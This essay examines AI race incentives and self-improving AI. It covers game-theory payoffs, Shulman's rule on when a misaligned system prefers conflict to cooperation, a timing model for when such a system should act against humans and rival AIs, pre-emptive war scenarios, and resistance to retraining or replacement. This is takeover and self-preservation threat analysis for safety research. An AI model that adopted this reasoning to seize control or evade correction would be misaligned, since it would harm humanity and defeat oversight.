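# Incentives to Race for More Capable AI and to Build Self-Improving AI

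## What the race incentives are and where the idea came from

In an AI race, each party speeds up because it expects to lose if it is slower than the others. The winner collects most of the gain, while a bad accident harms everyone, including people outside the race. Racing also discourages caution, because rivals can catch up while a developer investigates why a system misbehaves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which 272 experts could revise their ratings after reading one another's comments, describes developers or states rushing out systems for strategic or economic advantage, which raises the risk that they release unsafe ones.

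That description has two kinds of racer in it, companies and states. The AI system itself may be a third.

People can switch off or retrain a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would not endorse. With a long lead over those people and any rival system, it could pursue its aims without interference.

A company that is ahead sells the better product and attracts investment. If its systems also help with research, a small lead this year may become a larger one next year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) points out that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

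A state that is ahead in AI could hold military and economic power over its rivals. It would also no longer have to fear that a rival will get that power first.

These contests can overlap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China: either country may fall behind the other, the race may start a war, or humans may lose control of the systems they are building, in which case neither country wins.

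### The basic concepts

Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers meant it to pursue. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, describes a small real case. Researchers who wanted AI programs to play video games skilfully penalised them whenever they were "killed" and lost. The programs found elaborate sequences of moves that crashed the game just before they lost, so the loss never registered and they avoided the penalty. Similar behaviour would be more serious in a system that runs a company's servers.

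Instrumental goals are aims that are useful for almost any other aim. Getting money is one for people, since even someone who cares only about sailing can use it. Salib uses the field's standard example, a system whose only task is to make paper clips. The task doesn't include survival, but an unplugged machine makes no paper clips, so a capable enough system has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Resources and power would also help it make paper clips, so it has a reason to seek them too. The same reasoning applies to systems with other tasks. Salib treats words like "wants" and "fears" as possible metaphors. The arguments require only that the system acts as if it had such states, not that it has an inner life.

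Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which in turn do the same work better. The second part is harder to achieve, as an informal trial described in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows. Working as an ordinary user, the computer scientist Conitzer got an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch, using one short prompt. When asked for a better version, the system tried a range of changes, apparently with some success. But the small model it produced was far weaker than the system that built it and could not have taken over the work of building a successor.

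Companies disagree about how much of the work AI must do alone for the term to apply. Some use it for any contribution by AI to the next model, while others reserve it for a process that runs without people, according to the Associated Press story *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* in the Los Angeles Times. The looser phrase "automated AI research" covers AI systems doing the coding, experiments and design work that produce the next AI systems, whether or not people supervise.

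A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, permanently if it chooses. A six-month lead in chatbots can be good for a company's business, but it is not that kind of lead. In the usual example, a state's AI can locate and destroy every submarine and mobile missile launcher an adversary owns, or build a missile defence that stops every missile, which leaves the adversary without a working nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues describe this worry and the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect espionage to erode any lead. It is therefore far from certain that anyone could obtain such an advantage, but a government may race merely because it thinks a rival could.

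An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, that no party can improve on by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium because no single driver gains by switching to the left, and everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium for the same reason. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the people in it. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad one. Police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

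Conitzer puts recursive self-improvement into this form. Two players, who may be companies or countries, each decide whether to start it. Starting brings the starter a benefit of 1. It also does expected damage *r* to both players, and if both start, the damage adds up to 2*r*. With *r* set at 3/4, the payoffs are these:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | A: −1/2, B: −1/2 | A: 1/4, B: −3/4 |
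| **A holds back** | A: −3/4, B: 1/4 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B starts, A gets −1/2 by starting and −3/4 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 1/4 by starting and 0 by holding back. A does better by starting in either case, so starting is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same is true for B. Both therefore start and get −1/2 each, although each would have gotten 0 if both had held back.

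Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on *r*. In Conitzer's game, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does, so each player does better by starting whenever *r* is below 1. When both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is worse than the 0 each would get if neither started whenever *r* is above 1/2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. If *r* is 1/4, both players start and both are better off. If *r* is 3/2, starting hurts the starter even if the other player doesn't start, so a player who believed *r* was that high would not start. Much of the disagreement over whether AI developers are caught in a prisoner's dilemma is about the size of *r*.

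The other assumption to question is that the damage adds up. Perhaps recursive self-improvement is either fatal whoever starts it or harmless whoever starts it, and nobody knows which. A second start then adds no danger. With *r* at 3/2 the payoffs become:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | A: −1/2, B: −1/2 | A: −1/2, B: −3/2 |
| **A holds back** | A: −3/2, B: −1/2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

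Now neither choice is dominant. If B holds back, A should too, but if B starts, A bears the whole danger anyway and may as well take the benefit. The game has two equilibria, one where both start and one where neither does, and both players prefer the second. Conitzer compares the players to two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex whose builders may have used extremely flammable materials. If one neighbour lights candles every evening, the other gains no safety by not lighting any, but if neither does, neither has a reason to begin. Salib suspected in 2024 that AI development is a game of this kind.

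The two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, A wants to start even when certain that B will hold back, so promises do little unless something enforces them. In the candle house, a player who is confident that the neighbour will hold back will do the same, so reliable assurance is enough. Conitzer guesses that reality lies somewhere between the two. The tables also assume that both players face the same *r* and know its value, which is generous because Conitzer concludes that nobody yet understands the risk well enough to estimate it.

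### One loop, two claims

The idea that machines might overtake their makers is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, according to Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Most later writers start from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations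 often leave out this condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

The philosopher David Chalmers later examined the self-improvement loop in *The Singularity* (2010). He found that it depends mostly on one assumption, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability more than doubles in eight generations. If instead a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thought the assumption plausible and considered motive the likelier obstacle. People might refuse to pursue self-improving AI, or advanced systems might decline to create successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they could see that a successor would not serve their interests.

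Good's passage moves from what the machine *could* do to what *would* happen without saying who or what would start the process. Some later writers placed the motive in the machine itself. Omohundro (2008), for example, argued that almost any AI would want to improve itself because a better version would serve its goals from then on.

Others pointed to people's own reasons for making AI improve AI. Good's article opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Chalmers heard another reason at the West Point military academy, where cadets and staff discussed whether the American government might block such machines because of the danger. The consensus was that it would not, since blocking them at home would make it more likely that a foreign power built them first. OpenAI now openly states its aim of using AI to improve AI. Its advertisement for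 an *AI Systems Engineer, RSI* describes a Recursive Self-Improvement team that builds AI systems to speed up the company's research and ultimately conduct it. The magazine Foom reported that the organisers of a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement at a leading machine-learning conference expected more than 500 people. The AI researcher David Krueger told the magazine that the work was "unconscionable".

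The claim that an AI system would want to improve itself is independent of the claim that people would make it do so. A company could use a system with no inclination to build a successor to develop one anyway, through separate coding tasks and experiments. A system with that inclination could also attempt the work in secret, even if every company and government forbade it. The main argument of Salib's paper is that a capable AI system would have reason to avoid improving itself, because a more capable successor threatens it much as advanced AI threatens people. But Salib also warns that people could push AI to superhuman levels directly, without help from a self-improving system.

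Debates often confuse companies' incentives to build self-improving AI with an AI system's own drive to improve itself. Even if present systems have no such drive, that is no reason to expect companies to stop. An agreement among companies would also not change what a misaligned system would do if it had the chance.

This has become a practical matter because leading companies say that AI already does part of their AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Anthropic reported that its Claude model led 26% of the company's model research and development that month. People still set the priorities at OpenAI, which writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

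## Why a misaligned AI system would want a decisive lead quickly

A misaligned AI system has no customers to win or elections to fear. Any reason it has to hurry must come from the aim it pursues and from the parties that could stop it. The argument that it would hurry runs in four steps:

1. Greater capability and more resources help with almost any aim, so a system with almost any aim has a reason to get them.
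2. People, rival AI systems and newer versions of the system itself could each keep it from reaching that aim.
3. Some of these threats grow with time, so waiting has a cost even for a system that is becoming more capable.
4. A decisive strategic advantage would remove all of the threats at once. The system therefore has a reason to want one, and to want it before anyone else moves.

Critics have attacked the opening claim hardest. The claims about timing depend on numbers that nobody has.

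### Capability helps with almost any aim

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, applies the reasoning of the paper-clip example to a robot that cares only about winning chess games. It adds that the robot would guard its goal by resisting if its owners wanted to make it care about checkers too, because caring about checkers would lead it to play less chess.

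*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that a system prefers to get resources early because it can use them for longer and can keep others from taking them. Finding a better algorithm early also helps for longer, since the system does the work once and benefits for as long as it runs. A 10% saving on computing power is worth ten times as much to a system that will run for ten years as to one that will run for one.

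This reason for haste would exist even if nobody opposed the system, but it is weak. If a project will last a century, a year's delay loses about a hundredth of the benefit, which would hardly justify a dangerous gamble. The system would have a strong reason to hurry only if it had opponents.

The philosophers Thorstad and Gallow doubt that the general argument establishes even this much. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad separates three claims that writers on the subject tend to conflate: that power would help with a wide range of aims, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Few people rob banks, and even fewer try to rule the world. Thorstad himself would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Money would help with many of his aims, but he also cares about other people,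 fairness and the law.

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad finds that their theorems mostly establish something weaker, for example that an agent will tend to keep its options open or avoid shutdown. In one theorem, a superintelligent agent spreads resources over the regions of a universe and drains the regions whose fate doesn't matter to it. This result follows easily from the agent's indifference to those regions, but that indifference is an assumption. Thorstad also criticizes theorists for imagining a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to overpower humanity whose mind is modeled so simply that it can hardly represent a reason not to. Because the theorems assume next to nothing about the people who design the system, they show at most that designers must use some judgement.

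These objections apply to a proof, and they don't settle how a particular misaligned system would behave. Such a system may lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. But misalignment comes in degrees, and a system that pursues something its developers never intended can still care about not hurting people.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she would probably make. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other, but Sia may still be more likely to choose one of them. Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards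 self-improvement or gathering resources. Even where he finds a bias, the odds are only better than even.

Gallow says being a billionaire would help him with many things, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for her to stop to make herself smarter or richer, because the customer would wait longer. A decisive lead would be no use to her, even though she is in a great hurry.

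The random draw is a strong assumption, as Gallow acknowledges. Developers train systems for particular kinds of work, which may be long and ambitious more often than randomly drawn desires would be. A system that runs a company for years has more use for money than Sia does on average.

### People, rivals and replacements

Gallow's results give more support to the claim that a system would try to keep its present aims. This matters because companies ordinarily correct a misbehaving system by retraining it, and a system that cares about what happens after the retraining has something to lose.

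Rival AI systems also threaten a misaligned system's aim. Two systems that want most of the world's computing power for unrelated purposes cannot both have it. Such a rival can even come from the same company. Suppose one version of a system wants blue paper clips and its developers, in an update, produce a version that wants red ones. The old version gains nothing from red paper clips, and its position gets worse from the day of the update because the new version will have fewer faults and better training.

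How much a system loses by being replaced depends on how far its successor's goals differ from its own. If the successor would achieve nine tenths of what the old version wanted, the old version loses little and may have no reason to take risks to prevent the replacement. Salib uses the same worry about successors to argue against self-improvement, as a reason for a system to hold back from improving itself.

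None of this applies to a system that cares only about its immediate task. Under the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's conditions for dangerous power-seeking, a system must care about the consequences of its actions over a period long enough to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from extra computers, but it has no time to acquire them. Carlsmith thinks many commercial tasks are similarly short. Others take longer, such as managing a retirement portfolio or helping a company grow over five years. Training could also produce long-term concerns by accident. For example, a system that learns to avoid harm might come to care about preventing harm centuries from now. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of his conditions on planning and motivation, and that developers will keep building systems that do.

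### When acting beats cooperating

Having a motive is some way short of acting on it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that what matters is how a system values continued cooperation compared with a gamble that may succeed or fail. Sotala (2024), in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, the Polish translation of a book chapter, writes Shulman's rule as an inequality. Let *P* be the chance that hostile action succeeds, *S* the value of success to the system, *F* the value of failure and *C* the value of continuing to cooperate. The system acts if

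*P* × *S* + (1 − *P*) × *F* > *C*.

As long as success is worth more than failure, this is the same as

*P* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

The right-hand side is the lowest chance of success at which the gamble is worth taking. It rises if cooperation becomes more attractive or failure becomes worse, and falls if the prize grows.

Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to an employee who is thinking of stealing about $10 million from her company and believes she has a 50% chance of success. If she succeeds, she must flee abroad and live under another name. Carlsmith doesn't assign values to the outcomes, but suppose getting caught is worth 0 to her, getting away with the money 100, and keeping her job 60. She would then need a 60% chance of success to justify the attempt, so she doesn't try.

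Now suppose she learns that the company is about to dismiss her, so the honest course is worth only 30. A 30% chance of success would then be enough to make stealing the better bet, and she has a 50% chance. But she hates lying and stealing, and that may still stop her. If doing both lowers the value of either outcome by 25, success is worth 75, failure is worth −25, and the threshold rises to 55%, so she doesn't steal.

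Like an employee who expects to be fired, an AI system that expects its developers to replace it has less to gain from cooperating, even if its chance of gaining a decisive lead is the same as before.

Shulman concluded from the rule that a system that could plausibly, but not confidently, defeat humanity has a weaker motive for conflict than the usual picture of an all-powerful AI suggests. He proposed building systems whose demands people can satisfy with few resources. On the employee's scale, with failure at 0, a system that already gets 95 out of 100 by cooperating would need a 95% chance of success before it chose conflict. A system that wants as much of the universe as it can get might score its present situation at 1, so a 1% chance would be enough. Modest aims can therefore make even a quite capable system safe to live with, at least while it believes that people will keep their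 side of the arrangement. Shulman also proposed credible commitments to narrow the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it could take.

A decisive strategic advantage brings *P* close to 1, so the rule reduces to whether *S* is greater than *C*. Carlsmith points out that the system no longer needs to worry about failure. If it can win in many different ways, its scruples also matter less, because it can probably find a way that doesn't offend them. Even a very mild preference for control over the best it can get without control would then be enough.

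That explains why a system might want such an advantage, and also why it might never try to get one. Until it has the advantage, the risk of failure and any scruples it has weigh fully against trying. Its decision therefore depends heavily on how its chances of success would change if it waited.

### How long to wait

A simple model captures the trade-off. As a system learns and gathers resources over time, its chance of overcoming human resistance grows, but so does the number of rival systems. Suppose that once people can no longer stop them, all the systems compete and each is equally likely to win. A system's overall chance is then its chance of overcoming human resistance divided by the number of contenders, including itself. If newcomers tend to be stronger or weaker than older systems, an "effective" number that weights them accordingly replaces the count.

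The figures below are illustrative. In one case, the system's chance of winning against people starts at 1% and doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while the effective number of contenders starts at 1 and grows 1.5-fold a year. The other case swaps the growth rates.

| Year | Chance against people (doubling) | Contenders (×1.5) | Overall chance | Overall chance with the rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
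| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 16% | 5.1 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 64% | 11.4 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 6.6 | 100% | 14.8 | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

The fast-improving system should wait until year 6.6, when its chance against people reaches 100%. Waiting longer can't raise that chance, and the number of contenders keeps growing, so its overall chance peaks then, at about 7%. With the growth rates swapped, the overall chance falls by a quarter every year, so the system should act at the start, when that chance is 1%.

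Oddly, a weak system has more reason to act early than a strong one. Its best timing depends on how fast its chances grow compared with the competition's. A slow improver does best to act at once, because every year brings more systems that will overtake it. This would still be true if its starting chance were 10% or 0.1% instead of 1%.

For the same reason, a hasty plan can beat a thorough one. Suppose the fast improver instead chose a plan that never has more than a 50% chance against people but is ready in year 3, when there are about 3.4 contenders. Its overall chance would be nearly 15%, more than twice its chance with the thorough plan.

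The jump from "wait 6.6 years" to "act now" is partly an artefact of assuming that the system's chance against people and the number of contenders both grow at constant rates. The system's progress seems likelier to slow down gradually. In that case, it does best to wait while its chance grows by a larger percentage each year than the number of contenders does, and to act when the two rates are equal. That could happen at any time, and its chance against people may still be far below 100% when it does.

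A more serious weakness is that the model leaves out cooperation. It compares acting now with acting later and assumes that a system that never acts gets nothing. Under Shulman's rule, with success worth 100 and failure 0, a system with the 6.8% chance of success should act only if continued cooperation is worth less than 6.8. For the slow improver, the threshold is 1. A system that gets even a tenth of what it wants by working with people would therefore never act in either case, so the model is a guide to timing only for systems that expect very little from cooperation.

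The argument also assumes that every other system is equally an enemy. Systems might pool what they know and wait together to improve their chances against people. But this is close to a prisoner's dilemma, because each would have to trust partners that will become opponents once people are out of the way, and whichever strikes first may gain an edge. Rivals could also side with people against whichever system is closest to winning, since they would lose if it won. The leader's advantage would then be smaller than its lead in capability suggests.

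### A lead that can do damage without winning

A failed attempt to take over the world can still kill a great many people. For this reason, Sotala introduces the term "major strategic advantage", an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning serious harm on a global scale with ten million deaths or more. A system with no prospect of ruling the world, and so no decisive advantage, can still have a major strategic advantage if it is able to wreck civilisation, even if it would destroy itself in the process.

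The distinction lowers the threshold at which people should expect trouble. A system that seeks total control needs to believe it can get it, but one that wants more resources, or wants to be left alone, may only need to be able to make threats. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, an English summary of the same chapter, adds that a system might turn on its creators just to put itself in a position to resist a takeover by a stronger AI.

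Competition lowers the threshold further. If two systems could each win decisively given enough time to prepare, the longer either one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has a reason to act when its overall chance of winning is highest, even if that chance is slim. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned prototypes, none of them very capable, and each prototype concludes that another may be more capable. The prototypes turn on people knowing that they will probably fail, because they expect to do even worse by waiting. Society suffers catastrophic damage before it contains them.

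In Sotala's account, a system is also more likely to act if it expects little retaliation, has allies that would protect it, or faces imminent destruction. It is less likely to act if its aims include the welfare of living people, or if a small amount of resources satisfies it. Dependence on the human economy also restrains it, since damage to power supplies or factories would hurt the system too. This restraint weakens as automation reduces the system's need for human workers. Sotala lists irrationality as a factor that can make an attack either more or less likely, which seems right.

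The scenario of desperate prototypes depends on the assumption that a rival with a modest head start could win outright. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, disputes this. It argues that dominance depends on the gap between a system and its rivals rather than on any fixed level of capability, and that a small gap is usually not enough. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did but did not come to dominate it. Breakthroughs also take time to turn into power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. Meanwhile, a rival can block the leader without matching it in everything, and finding a way to do so usually takes less time than achieving dominance.

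The historical cases are suggestive at best, because states have to train soldiers and build factories, while software can copy itself. Wu also concedes that a single system might win if it improved very quickly. Still, the claim that defending is easier than dominating doesn't depend on the nuclear example, and it suggests that decisive leads are rarer than the fourth step of the argument implies.

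It is less clear that this would make a misaligned system more patient. If leads are hard to turn into dominance, *P* is low, and by Shulman's rule most systems should go on cooperating. But if leads are also short-lived, a system that is briefly ahead and badly off under cooperation has its best chance now. In the timing model, waiting isn't worthwhile when rivals catch up quickly. Even a short-lived lead could be a major strategic advantage while it lasts.

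### Fighting or settling

People could also offer a misaligned AI system something, so a deal might suit both sides better than a fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein examines this possibility with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why states fight even though fighting is wasteful. Goldstein considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with people's. Far more powerful systems would have no reason to bargain with people.

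In the model, two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. The winner of a war takes whatever the war doesn't destroy. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war. Such splits exist because war destroys resources, and the more it would destroy, the wider their range.

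Goldstein gives two main reasons why a deal might fail anyway. One is that the sides disagree about who would win. Test scores for an AI system don't translate into odds of victory, and there has been no earlier war between people and AI to judge from. Many people may also refuse to believe that a machine could be a real opponent. If they put their own chance of winning at 100%, they expect 0.8 from war and will accept nothing less, which leaves at most 0.2 for the AI. If the AI thinks its chance is 50%, it expects 0.4 from fighting, so no split satisfies both.

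The other reason is that the balance of power is shifting, so neither side can trust a deal to last. Goldstein expects AI systems to grow stronger through larger training runs, sudden jumps in ability and perhaps recursive self-improvement. A deal that satisfies an AI today would no longer satisfy it once it was stronger, and people can foresee that it would ask for more.

Suppose, to take an invented example of when this leads to war, that people and an AI divide a pot of 1 in each of two rounds. A war in the first round decides who gets both pots, and war destroys a fifth of any pot fought over. The AI's chance of winning is 10% now and will be 80% in the second round. If people fight now, they expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from each pot, or 1.44 in total. If they keep the peace, the AI can insist on at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the second pot, because it could expect that much from fighting.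 That leaves people at most 0.36, so even if they got the whole first pot they would have only 1.36, and they do better by attacking. If the AI's chance were going to rise only to 50%, people could keep up to 0.6 of the second pot, or up to 1.6 in total, and a deal would be possible.

In this example, war follows even though both sides know all the odds and reason correctly. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as one case of a state acting before a rival could grow stronger. An AI that expects such an attack may strike first, even though its chances are poor and it would otherwise have preferred to wait.

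A misaligned system can be both a rising and a declining power. It is probably getting stronger relative to people, which is a reason to wait, but it is getting weaker relative to the systems that will replace it, which is a reason to act quickly. Human fear also gives it a reason to act quickly.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Goldstein cites work by James Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can keep adjusting a deal if power shifts gradually, but not if it shifts suddenly. Some disputes between people and AI would also be hard to settle because the settlement itself would shift power. For example, if people let a system improve itself a little, it becomes stronger and can press for more. If the system accepts an off-switch, it gives up much of its ability to enforce the rest of the deal.

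Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, so that both sides make similar estimates, and a cap on how fast those capabilities increase. He would also consider letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. Historically, a rising power that profits from the existing order has had less reason to overturn it, and an AI system with something to gain from cooperation has a higher *C* in Shulman's rule. A cap would make the power shift smaller and slow the arrival of rivals and replacements. A desperate system would then have less reason to gamble early, though a patient one could use the extra time to improve its odds.

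## Why a misaligned AI system might decline to improve itself

An AI system that makes itself more capable takes a risk, because whatever it builds, or becomes by retraining itself, may not share its present aims. For this reason, Salib doubts Omohundro's expectation that almost any AI would want to improve itself.

### The successor may want something else

The usual case for fearing advanced AI rests on three claims: aligning a capable system is hard, any level of capability can go with any aim (the orthogonality thesis), and resources and survival are useful for almost any aim. None of these claims depends on who the builder is, so Salib applies them to an AI that builds another AI. In Salib's example, a paper clip system builds a stronger system to collect the world's steel. The steel collector begins dismantling the computers its maker runs on, and when the maker tries to disable it,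 the steel collector destroys the maker.

An AI that copies its objective function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training, into a successor can still end up competing with that successor. Suppose the formula gives a system credit only for paper clips that it makes itself. The successor then gets credit only for its own clips, so the two compete for the same steel, and the successor is the stronger competitor. The AI does seem better placed than people to give a successor the same aim, because developers write down an AI's objective function, whereas nobody can write out human values in full.

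The original could avoid this by tying both systems to a single score, stored in one place, so that a clip made by either counts for both. Salib's main objection is that the original may not care about the score. Training can leave a system with an aim that merely coincided with a high score, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people came to value food and sex, and still do even though they now understand evolution. Few people would agree to stop minding starvation in exchange for more fertile descendants.

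AI researchers have produced the same effect in a small experiment. They rewarded a system for opening chests in a virtual environment, where each chest took one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key earned more reward. When the researchers moved the system to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

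Salib applies this to the paper clip system. Its training rewarded it for making clips, it made them by bending metal, and it came to value bending metal. It now trains a successor on the same score. The successor finds that casting clips in moulds earns a much higher score, so it learns to value casting. It makes more clips, but the original never valued clips themselves, and the metal it would have bent now goes into moulds. The original would want to stop the successor, and the successor, foreseeing this, would have a reason to strike first, so the original does better by never building it.

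A misaligned AI system can't easily pass its real aim on to a successor, because the aim is spread across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than written in a line of code. To copy the aim, the system would first have to find and interpret it, which is much the same problem that people trying to align AI haven't solved. Retraining itself instead of building a separate successor doesn't help, since further training can change what it values. One reader suggested that a system could keep backups and undo any change that went wrong. Salib replied that the changed system would not want to go back, because it would want to keep its new aims.

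### Three abilities, six orders

Salib argues that whether a system would decline to improve itself depends on when it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to see that an improved system might have different aims, and to align an improved system with its own aims. It could acquire them in any of six orders. A system that can't see the risk will go ahead. One that can align its successor has little to fear, and might even accept being replaced.

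| Order in which the abilities appear | What the system does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improve, see the risk, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| 2. Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| 3. See the risk, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor | Low |
| 4. See the risk, align, improve | Holds back until it can do both | Low |
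| 5. Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| 6. Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Fear stops a system from improving itself only while it is able to do so, understands the danger and can't yet remove it. This happens only in orders 1 and 3, where the system solves alignment last. Order 4 gets its low rating because the system must solve alignment and master AI research without help from earlier improvements. Once it has done both, fear doesn't stop it from improving itself. Fear never stops the system in orders 2, 5 and 6.

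Salib thinks order 3 is by far the most likely, assuming that easier abilities usually arrive before harder ones. To see the risk, a system needs to know that it has aims and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also know a great deal about machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because aligned systems are only one of many kinds of capable system that someone could build, and a builder trying to make one will probably produce many unaligned ones first.

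The evidence fits this ranking. Most people can understand why a powerful machine with the wrong aims would be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. In 2024 Salib found that GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, could explain the danger, including the danger one AI poses to another, but did not seem very good at AI research. AI systems have since taken on a good deal of that research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but alignment remains unsolved.

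The argument for order 3 is weaker where it depends on the assumption that improvement requires understanding. A system with plenty of computing power might try thousands of changes to itself and keep whatever scores well, without realizing that its aims could shift. Salib correctly regards this as less reliable than deliberate research, but natural selection produced complex organisms through a similar process.

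Salib predicted from order 3 that AI progress would level off for a while at roughly human ability, at least if the systems had any influence over it. Capabilities have kept rising since 2024, but people have directed the work, so the prediction remains untested. Also, a system that explains a danger when asked would not necessarily refuse to work because of it.

Salib argues that even the alarming orders give some reason for optimism. Orders 4, 5 and 6 are likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they should soon solve alignment too. Orders 2, 5 and 6 are likely only if alignment is easier than noticing the danger, which would mean that alignment happens more or less by itself. Perhaps any sufficiently intelligent system discovers the same moral truths, in which case people would be safe if those truths match human values.

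This reasoning assumes that alignment is about equally hard for everyone, which may not be true. People want a successor to respect a large and partly unspoken set of values, while a system that wants only bent metal has much less to pass on. The fear of successors might then restrain systems with complicated aims, including those closest to human values, but not systems with crude ones. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, an online discussion, one participant argued that an AI could copy its goal far more easily than people could turn their morals into a program. Another replied that a goal can be somewhere in an AI's code without being in a part that can be taken out and reused. The second participant has the stronger argument for systems made by present methods. Salib's metal bender has about as simple an aim as a system could have, yet its successor still turns out wrong, because it is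 hard to get any chosen aim into a new system reliably.

### Gans's paper clip economy

The economist Gans (2018) had reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, which models a "jungle" economy where the strong take from the weak. People are ranked by strength from 0 to 1. An AI can buy strength, and once it reaches strength *y* it takes everything that people below *y* own. It keeps buying strength as long as the next person's property is worth more than the extra strength needed to seize it.

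In an invented example, everyone owns an equal share of resources that total 1. If reaching strength *y* uses *y*² of those resources, the AI stops at *y* = 1/2, having seized 1/2 and used 1/4. If reaching each strength uses only a quarter as much, every increase gains the AI more than it uses, so it seizes everything, uses 1/4 and has 3/4 left for paper clips. Gans calls this outcome the paper clip apocalypse.

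Up to this point the AI gains strength by spending resources. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with their own goals, because specialists learn faster than generalists, and that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would be stronger than its maker and would put everything it seized into getting more power. The paper clip AI would end up with no paper clips, so it never switches the specialist on. It does switch on research specialists, which can't seize anything. Since it then gets resources only through trade, Gans concludes that its existence can't make people worse off.

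Salib admires Gans's paper but calls two of its assumptions highly debatable: that an AI can improve only through narrower specialists, and that it can't solve alignment. Gans had discussed both. He considers whether a paper clip AI might program its specialist to hand over the resources and then switch itself off, but argues that the specialist could never be sure its maker had no further need of it, so it would stay on and keep gathering power. He has no such answer for an AI that can grow stronger while staying committed to its original aim, and accepts that the apocalypse would then follow. Salib's version of the argument doesn't rely on specialists, because it covers a system that retrains itself.

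### Safe improvements and worthwhile gambles

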